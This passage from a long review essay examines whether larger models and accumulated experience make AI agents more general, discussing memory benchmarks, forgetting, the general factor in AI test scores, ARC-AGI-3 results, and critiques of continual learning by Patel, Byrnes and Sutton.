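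The models also differed in how much experience they could use. DeepSeek improved from 79.8% to 82.7% with 12 guidelines, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 guidelines selected for each task, reaching 55.4%, and fell to 51.2% with all 199. If this holds more widely, a stronger model can keep improving as guidelines are added beyond the number at which a weaker model starts to do worse. Model strength and experience would in that sense reinforce each other, even if each guideline helped the stronger model no more than the weaker one.

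Jayaram and colleagues conclude that memory mostly turns near misses into successes. DeepSeek improved most on tasks of medium difficulty, where its success rate rose from 81% to 98%. The weak model, gpt-oss-120b, also improved on individual hard tasks, from 19% to 32%. Jayaram and colleagues describe the hard tasks as a ceiling for this model, but that holds only by their stricter measure, which requires success on every variant of a task. By that measure, it stayed below 10%.

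Memory can also hurt strong models. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, turned records of past bug fixes into short documents on how to locate, understand, fix and verify each bug. They gave five Claude models the document that seemed most relevant to each of 99 new bugs:

| Model | Bugs fixed without memory | Bugs fixed with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 |
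| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the document gives a middling agent some direction but distracts a strong one that would have found the bug anyway. Opus 4.8 still fixed only 42 bugs when they gave it a document about the past bug labelled as related, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the whole loss. But each figure comes from a single run. Sonnet 4.5 fixed between 23 and 26 bugs in three runs without memory, so most of these differences could be noise, though the loss of eight for Opus 4.8 is harder to dismiss that way.

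The content of the memory may explain why GPT-5.5's performance did not suffer in the same way on AppWorld. Its guidelines there came from its own successful and failed attempts at tasks in particular apps, and general skill is no substitute for knowing details such as how many results a given app shows per page. Accounts of other people's bugs are less useful to a model that already programs well.

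### When the model can read everything

Better models also reduce the need to organise experience. *MemoryTax* (2026) compares Mem0, the system that extracts facts from conversations, with simply giving the model the whole conversation history. These are the scores on LoCoMo in percent:

| Model | Mem0 | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 95 |

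Building the memory also cost more than answering all the questions from the full history. But both methods give the model access to the past, which a model of any size needs in order to know what a user said last month. A stronger model only removed the need to select facts from that history here, and selection would become necessary again once the history no longer fit in the context window. On the same benchmark, *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) reports that memory raised a small model's score by 15 points, although it hurt answers about the timing of events.

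Some benchmarks show little benefit from model size once agents have memory. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised scores by only 0.038 on average, while scores for different memory designs differed by up to 0.45. Comparing an average with the widest gap exaggerates the contrast, but design clearly mattered. *HABIT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer a user's habits, found small and irregular differences between Qwen3 models from 4 to 235 billion parameters. One memory system's score rose from 29% to 33%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The test procedure also changed between models, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

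Studies of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of work, tend to suggest that skills can replace some of the benefit of a larger model. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that carefully prepared skills raised scores by an average of 16.6 points and could partly substitute for a larger model on procedural tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found larger relative gains for the smaller models in the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families. But according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), the skills that models wrote for themselves in SkillsBench were no substitute for the prepared ones. Most of this benefit therefore comes from someone else's expertise, so these results don't show that a small agent can make up for its size by learning from its own work.

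### Whether larger models forget more

These comparisons mostly leave the main model's weights fixed. If an agent stores experience by changing those weights, larger models may have a further disadvantage. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that, between 1 and 7 billion parameters, larger models forgot more when trained on a series of new tasks. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) attributes the finding to Luo and colleagues, who reported losses of domain knowledge and reasoning ability, including a drop of about 10% on MMLU.

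One possible reason is that a larger model starts with more knowledge to lose. Its score could drop by more points and it could still know more than the smaller model afterwards. The range of model sizes is also narrow, since many current models are far larger than 7 billion parameters.

Later evidence suggests size isn't the only cause. The same review lists a 2025 comparison by Haque in which the damage depended on a model's architecture and the quality of its original training. Some models deteriorated sharply and others barely changed. This casts doubt on a general rule that larger models forget more, though it doesn't refute the earlier result.

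Keeping new knowledge in a separate module avoids much of the problem. When Cao, Wang and colleagues continued training all the weights of a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, its average accuracy on nine general language tasks fell from 67.5% to 60.8%. When they left the weights unchanged and attached a Memory Decoder trained on the same articles, average accuracy rose to 69.8%.

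## Whether the gains amount to general ability

A larger model or a fuller store of notes can raise an agent's scores without making it more general. To tell the difference, researchers need a definition of generality, and they use at least three:

| Meaning | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Breadth | How well one system does across many kinds of task |
| General factor | How closely scores on different tests rise and fall together across many systems |
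| Learning speed | How much experience a system needs to master something new |

A model can do well by one definition of general ability and badly by another. For example, it may answer questions well in every academic subject and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar game. The general factor is especially easy to misread because it describes a group of models, not any single model.

### Breadth across tasks

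Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E[ f_M(t) ], for tasks t drawn from Q

where f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q sets how often each kind of task comes up. They prefer this to measuring "intelligence" because it doesn't assume a hidden trait behind the scores. But the answer depends on Q. Suppose the coding agent's success rate on software rises from 50% to 70% and nothing else changes. If software makes up 90% of Q, its generality rises by 18 points. If software makes up 10%, it rises by 2.

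An average also hides where a model fails, which could be on the hardest tasks or on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore look at the success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h, and calculate its spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. They treat 1/S as a measure of generality, because a model that reliably solves easy tasks and then drops off sharply as they get harder has a small spread. But the measure works badly for tracking improvement. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond it has S² = H³/12, so doubling H cuts 1/S by about 65%, and the agent is rated less general even though it solves more tasks.

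Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, fix the mix of tasks in advance. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of how human mental abilities are organised, and give each a weight of 10%:

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
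|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

Storage here means acquiring and keeping new information, such as learning a procedure and later carrying it out when given its name. Retrieval means producing ideas fluently from what the model already knows, without making things up. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the zeros for storage are poor evidence about the best current agents.

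Storage is one of ten abilities scored separately. An agent with notes that got full marks for storage and otherwise matched GPT-5 would score 67% in total, compared with GPT-5's 57%. To raise the total further, temporal scaling would have to improve the other nine abilities through experience, and the strong scaling claim depends on that improvement.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storage still gets 9 points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports geometric means, which multiply the scores and take a root, so one very low score pulls down the overall result.

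Whether memory looks like a breakthrough could depend on how the scores are averaged. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 50% and nothing else changed, its plain average would rise from 57% to 62%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 57%. The individual scores are therefore more informative than any total.

### How a general factor works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, g, to explain it. Researchers now run the same analysis on AI, treating each model as a test-taker. Suppose that many models take four tests, and that their scores have these correlations, where 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means that they show no such relation:

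| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **Coding** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Science** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Knowledge** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

Researchers look for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first principal component, one common way to estimate a general factor. When the correlations are fairly similar, its share of the variation is about

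share ≈ (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

where K is the number of tests and r is the average correlation between different tests. Here K is 4 and r is 0.7, so a single number per model captures about 78% of the variation. With four completely unrelated tests, the share would still be 25%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's cognitive test scores. The factor tends to be stronger in AI models. Krakauer reports that in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

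Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also found one factor in creative work, which accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. This factor remained after the researchers removed the part that skill at letter-string analogies could explain.

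These studies used different tests and methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. But in all of them, models that did well on one standard test usually did well on the others.

### Why scores can rise together

A strong factor doesn't establish that models have a single general ability, because at least three other things can produce it.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a group that includes models from 2023 and 2025 will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer tested this with 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in the raw scores and 77% after he subtracted each benchmark's average improvement over time. The trend therefore explains some of the shared variation, but not all of it.

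Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025) examined 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle on a public leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The average correlation between scores on the puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor model of his data, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In his own model, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, two factors explained 41% and 36%. But the split was almost the same, 41% and 37%, in a version with the S-curve and no size term. Most of the change from one dominant factor to two seems to come from the S-curve, so the drop in correlations is better evidence for his argument about size.

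This result is compatible with the joint scaling claim, because size should produce a general factor if enlarging a model improves many skills at once. But the factor alone can't show whether the skills improved because they share a mechanism.

Shared training data is the hardest explanation to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If those collections contain plenty of both algebra and law, a model that absorbs more of the text will improve at both, even if the two skills have nothing in common. Adjusting for release date or parameter count doesn't remove this effect. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson suggested that people's test scores may correlate for a related reason, because each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities.

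### Whether the general factor is fading

Krakauer argues that the factor rose and then fell. He collected published scores for 39 models and analysed four benchmarks within separate periods: MMLU, GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Only some of the models had scores on all four:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
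|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his view, every skill improved together at first because companies were all training larger models on more data. Then they began to specialise, and some released reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering.

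The 64% is very weak evidence for this. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test on four benchmarks. He tests other periods by shuffling the scores to remove any real relationship between benchmarks. With seven models, shuffled scores produced a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. Chance would produce one that large more often with only four models.

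Saturated benchmarks could also cause such a fall. When every model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small, and random error makes up more of them. If two tests are equally reliable, then

observed correlation = true correlation × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the models' true scores and N is the variance of the error. Suppose that the true correlation is always 0.95 and that random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed correlation is 0.91 and the first component of four tests is about 94%. If the models bunch together near the top and the standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, the observed correlation is 0.48 and the first component is about 61%. The factor seems to collapse, although the relationship between the underlying skills hasn't changed.

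Krakauer has better evidence for an earlier decline. With the science test GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the first component fell from 92% in the period to March 2024 to 77% in the period to September 2024, with seven models in each. He argues that the periods are too short for the general improvement of newer models to explain the drop. But the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one about six months, so this improvement had more time to inflate the earlier figure. The decline may be real, but fourteen models are too few to establish its size.

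Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he removes the first component, and concludes that progress on one skill comes partly at the expense of another. But the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off, because removing the component forces the weighted residual scores to sum to zero. With five tests and nearly equal weights, the remaining correlations must average about −1/4 regardless of the models, and his average is −0.24. Which tests remain positively correlated may still be informative.

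### Higher scores with a weaker factor

Even a real decline wouldn't mean that models were becoming less general. Correlations depend on how models differ from each other, not on how good they are. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model A | 40 | 40 |
| Earlier model B | 50 | 50 |
| Earlier model C | 60 | 60 |
| Later model D | 75 | 80 |
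| Later model E | 80 | 90 |
| Later model F | 85 | 80 |

Among the earlier models, scores on the two subjects have a correlation of 1, and one component explains all the variance. Among the later models, the correlation is 0 and the largest component explains 50%, the lowest possible share for two tests. Yet every later model beats every earlier one at both subjects. The pattern is milder in Krakauer's data, where average scores rose from 59% to 80% while the share of variance explained by one factor across five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77%.

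Krakauer suggests that progress towards AGI should show up as a single component that accounts for more and more of the variation in models' scores. That would show that models differ mainly along one dimension, but they could all still be weak. And if every model could do everything perfectly, the scores wouldn't vary and there would be no component to find.

The factor studies are also limited as evidence on the joint scaling claim, because Krakauer, Kearns, and Haznitrama and colleagues all analysed models that don't keep experience from one test to the next. Their results can show how abilities vary with size or release date, but not how accumulated experience affects those abilities.

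Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a test in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves. Because the models lacked memory, they always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. Adding automatic notes that restated the current position made no statistically clear difference. For these models, the difficult part was using the information, and an agent with years of notes could find that just as hard.

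### Learning speed in unfamiliar games

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. On this view, how efficiently a system learns is a better measure of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

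The test consists of turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to explore, work out the rules and how to win, and then plan. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, a measure that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

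ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the test, reported 0.26% for the best AI and 100% for humans when it launched the test in March 2026. The human figure doesn't describe an average player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. AI scores then rose very quickly, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize:

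| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of the jump came from a change in what the models could remember. ARC Prize's original software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and, when the record grew too long, dropped its oldest part. OpenAI instead kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised older history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

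ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on games that are not fully public. In one condition, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it kept its internal reasoning state and a summary of earlier play:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
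| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model kept only its notes, its score depended heavily on how long it thought before each move, but when it kept its reasoning, extra thinking made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that what an agent keeps during a task affects how quickly it learns, and that written notes can leave out much of what matters.

At maximum effort with its reasoning retained, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but now accepts that Astra has surpassed them by this measure. Weaker models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on it, despite scoring 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

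ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The action count also leaves out experience from before the game. AdA similarly adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people, but after the equivalent of more than a century of play. A model trained on a vast number of puzzle games could learn the next one in very few actions and still be slow to learn a trade.

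The main gap in the evidence on temporal scaling is whether experience carries over from one game to the next. The two memory conditions differ in what the model retains while it plays one game, and the scores don't show whether playing fifty games makes it faster at the fifty-first. Researchers could test this by giving two agents the games in random order, with one keeping its notes throughout and the other starting each game with none.

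### Testing an agent before and after long experience

That comparison would still cover only games. To find out whether experience makes an agent more general, researchers would need to give it a long period of work in one field and look for improvement everywhere else. The experiment could have five steps:

1. **Test the new agent.** It takes a broad set of tests, none of them close to saturation, without storing anything from them.
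2. **Let it work.** The agent spends months in a single field, such as maintaining payments software, and keeps what it learns.
3. **Make a reset copy.** Researchers duplicate the agent and wipe the experience from one copy, as in any reset comparison.
4. **Test both copies.** They take new versions of the same tests, under equal conditions and with their memories frozen.
5. **Repeat with other agents.** Some have larger or smaller models, and others spend the same amount of time on varied work.

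The gain on each test is the experienced copy's score minus the reset copy's. The reset copy should score about the same as the new agent did in the first round of tests. If it doesn't, the new test versions are probably easier or harder, or the reset was incomplete.

The pattern of gains matters more than the average. These invented results show two possibilities after fifty Mondays of payments work:

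| Test (% success) | Reset copy | Experienced copy, narrow gain | Experienced copy, broad gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same payments software | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| Another company's software | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Analysing laboratory data | 45 | 45 | 52 |
| Reviewing contracts | 60 | 59 | 66 |
| Learning unfamiliar games | 40 | 40 | 49 |

The two experienced copies are equally good at payments work. On other work, the narrow gain averages less than 1 point and includes a small loss, perhaps from negative transfer. The broad gain averages 8 points and would be strong evidence for the temporal half of the strong claim.

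A score on the general factor would be a poor substitute for these separate results. The five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis have nearly equal weights, so a gain of 2 standard deviations on one benchmark raises a model's factor score about as much as a gain of 0.4 on each of the five. An agent that improved on only one benchmark could therefore seem to have gained general ability.

The experiment would have to be large. If success rates are near 50%, each copy would need about 2,100 independent tasks to reduce the margin of error on the difference in their success rates to 3 percentage points. Giving both copies the same tasks would usually reduce that number. Researchers would also need several agents with separate work histories, since one agent might write unusually good or bad notes.

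Comparing models of different sizes would show whether larger models gain more outside the field they worked in from the same experience, as the joint part of the claim suggests. If every model improved only at payments software, a specific prediction of the strong claim would be false, which partly answers the objection that the claim can't be refuted. Testing agents with varied work histories would help explain that result. If those agents improved on unfamiliar tests and the payments agents didn't, the variety of experience would matter more than the amount.

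## Objections to scale as a route to generality

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a large scale, so the strong scaling claim still depends heavily on argument. Most of its critics accept that models have become very capable, but doubt that larger models and longer records will produce an agent that can master any job it is given.

### Learning on the job

Patel made the best-known case against today's models in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours using them to build tools for his podcast that tidied up transcripts and picked out clips to post. He rated the tools five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what his audience liked, and he knew no way to give a model that kind of experience.

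Patel compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. The analogy counts especially against external stores, because the notes they hold are instructions of this kind. Patel also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

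Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Patel was describing a systems problem and not a learning problem. He argued that hardly anyone gives a model the background that an employee has. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens. That would already fit in some context windows, but Lambert had never tried giving it to a model. He expected tools to manage such material better in 2026, and in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation in 2027. He thought that models would not learn the way people do, but that users would not be able to tell the difference. He conceded that this might not produce what the leaders of AI companies call superintelligence.

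The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested some simple fixes. An engineer can explain the reason for an improvement in a code comment, where the agent will see it before deleting anything. Someone with a distinctive style can save a set of edited passages and show them to the model every time.

Patel's experience partly supports these replies. When he wrote an essay with a model and rewrote the first few paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones became good. The model had picked up his style from the text, then lost it when the session ended. A system that showed it the same paragraphs again would probably recover much of the benefit. The saxophone is a harder case because a player's skill largely can't be written down, so better context management does little to help.

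Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, did not think this had happened by September 2026. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published by Patel (2026), he was asked what might explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. He named a continued failure to solve continual learning as one possible explanation, although he thought that scenario unlikely.

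Test results from 2026 are mixed. In Epoch AI's board-game test, a few of the newest models improved substantially with practice. But on Continual Learning Bench, agents often failed to reuse what they had found, which fits Patel's argument. Plain in-context learning also beat the dedicated memory systems on that benchmark, which fits Lambert's. Asawa, who led the benchmark, complained in a talk that AI conferences discuss how smart agents are and not how much they learn.

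Douglas's forecast therefore looks too optimistic, unless "satisfying" means only that notes and long contexts are good enough for many jobs. Patel's forecast of December 2025, which a reader quotes in the comments at Dwarkesh Podcast, fits the evidence better. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years away.

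The absence of a released system is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company could have a working method and still choose to keep its models' weights fixed. If a model learned from every conversation, hostile users could teach it to behave badly. Transformer also reports a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release.

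One technical part of the objection, catastrophic forgetting, has weakened. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues that forgetting is much less serious in large pretrained models than in the small networks used in earlier research. Developers train a language model in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. In wider networks, the updates for different tasks also overlap less, so they interfere with each other less. This evidence conflicts with the finding that models of 7 billion parameters forgot more than models of 1 billion, so size alone probably doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

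The essay argues that positive transfer is missing. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician, but they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. This gap is a more serious problem for the joint scaling claim than forgetting, because an agent could remember everything it had ever done and still be no quicker at learning anything new.

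### Imitating a learner

Language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that no amount of such training can produce a continual learner.

Byrnes imagines a network that learns the video game Breakout from scratch by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds. A second network watches this process and learns to imitate it, and engineers then freeze the second network's weights. To keep improving as the first one would, the second network has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, because the only realistic way to find out what a learning algorithm does after a million steps is to run it. In that case, the learning comes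 from the algorithm and not from imitation.

Byrnes's main thought experiment concerns a model trained on text from which engineers have removed all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. The engineers put several textbooks on the subject in the model's context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail because the ideas build on each other, and nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding matrix multiplication. A person studies the books over weeks, and learning each idea changes her brain in ways that help her understand the next. The model's weights are frozen, so it would reach the later ideas without having learned the earlier ones.

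This argument is based on the limited depth of transformers. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one. A model with 100 layers therefore has at most 100 consecutive steps to build one new idea on another before it must produce the next token.

A commenter replies that models can escape this limit by writing. Each token they produce becomes input to the first layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to a million steps in sequence. The model could write an explanation of matrices that its early layers can process, then use it to approach eigenvectors. But only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits.

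Byrnes answers that the model's notes are no different from a textbook, so if the model can't make sense of the published explanations, it won't make sense of its own either. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit itself, notice when one has failed, and try another. Neither can settle this by argument, because it depends on how good such explanations can get, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra test.

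Existing experiments count against the broadest version of the claim. AdA and the language models that Lin and colleagues trained on word games improved over several attempts with frozen weights, because reinforcement learning had taught them to use their memory. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline. But these games involve a few new rules rather than many new concepts that build on one another, so they don't test the linear algebra prediction.

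Evidence from pure imitation is harder to interpret. Another commenter cites *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network trained on the records of a learning agent later improved faster than that agent had. Byrnes compares this to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent and then does it in two. In his analogy, the viewer has learned how to beat that opponent rather than how to learn. He proposes cutting off the records well before the original agent reaches its best score, to see whether the imitator keeps improving past anything it has observed. The commenter concedes that the published result doesn't show such improvement.

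Some readers point out that the argument is about transformers with fixed weights and has little to do with imitation. This seems right, because the depth limit would be the same if the model had trained entirely by reinforcement learning. For temporal scaling, this means that if Byrnes is correct, an external store can supply facts and reminders but can't give an agent a new field of knowledge, however large the store grows. Changes to the weights would not face the same limit. The depth argument therefore favors parametric memory but doesn't prove that scaling experience must fail. Byrnes is more pessimistic. His article sets aside whether a language model could learn by repeatedly training on its own output, but in the discussion he says he doesn't believe such a system could invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights.

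### How much data each skill takes

Other critics accept that models could keep learning, but argue that they would learn far too slowly for it to matter. They often cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It learned first from a large collection of human games and then from 60,000 years of play against itself. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

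Some critics define general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, as distinct from having a large collection of skills acquired slowly. They argue that more scale can't close the gap because many skills have no data to scale up. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons. The electricity required is also prohibitive. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that expanding the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. His estimate assumes that the methods won't become more efficient, which is disputed.

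A good reply has to separate the data needed to build a learner from the data the learner needs for its next task. Software can spread the first over many copies. If a million copies of AlphaStar shared its 60,000 years of training, each copy's share would be about three weeks. People also take a long time to train, as Mowshowitz points out. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency.

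However, copying doesn't help when the task changes. StarCraft players keep inventing strategies, and some suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the small group at the top met it often enough to learn its weaknesses. AlphaStar had no way to learn theirs. A program like this has an advantage over a person in a best-of-five match but would lose it over a hundred games in a month. The coding agent would likewise lose its advantage if the payments team kept replacing its tools.

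Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, treats models' poor data efficiency as a difference of degree that developers are steadily reducing. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best human learners with similar computation, existing hardware would be enough for a vastly superhuman system. Nobody has built such a system, so current methods must either learn less from each example than people do or need far more computation to learn as much.

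Greenblatt expects developers to work around the problem before they solve it, by building many practice environments and using computation where data are scarce. He thinks AI will probably be able to do all of AI research before it can match the best people at learning on the job.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 have weakened the claim that models can't learn a new task from little data, at least for games with fixed rules. They don't address how much training the models needed beforehand. They also don't show that a model can learn quickly in fields where people have written down very little, which is where the objection is now strongest.

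### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton wrote the classic essay in favour of scale, yet he thinks scaling language models is a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarises Sutton's position as being that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scale will remove the need for a new architecture, which will make a separate training phase unnecessary. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also finds it strange that people need the term "continual learning", because in his view all learning is continual.

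Sutton's main reason is what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation. An approximation that works well in one place will work badly in another, so an agent has to keep adjusting, and no fixed training set can prepare it in advance. According to The Tech's (2026) report on a lecture he gave at MIT, Sutton wants agents not only to learn but also to become more complex while they run, by forming abstractions that no engineer gave them.

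His proposed alternative is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that an agent can use as a unit, like a subroutine in a program. *The Oak Architecture* describes a process of five steps that builds abstractions without end. For the coding agent, it might run like this:

1. **Construct a feature.** The agent starts to represent whether the services that the tests need are running.
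2. **Pose a subtask.** It sets itself the problem of getting them to run.
3. **Learn an option.** It practises until it has a reliable way of doing this.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** It learns to predict the result, for instance that the services take two minutes to start and that the tests then work.
5. **Plan with the model.** On a new task, it considers "start the services" as one step, without thinking about every command.

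The new options and predictions provide material for further features, so later abstractions can build on earlier ones.

All parts of the system learn continually, and each weight has its own step size. In simplified form, weight wᵢ changes by

Δwᵢ = −αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where L is the agent's current error and αᵢ is the step size for that weight alone. The agent learns the step sizes as well, by checking which settings would have helped it predict new data. A weight that holds reliable knowledge can end up with a tiny αᵢ and hardly move, while one that tracks a changing situation keeps a large one. This is a direct answer to the stability–plasticity trade-off, since a single step size would force the same compromise on every weight.

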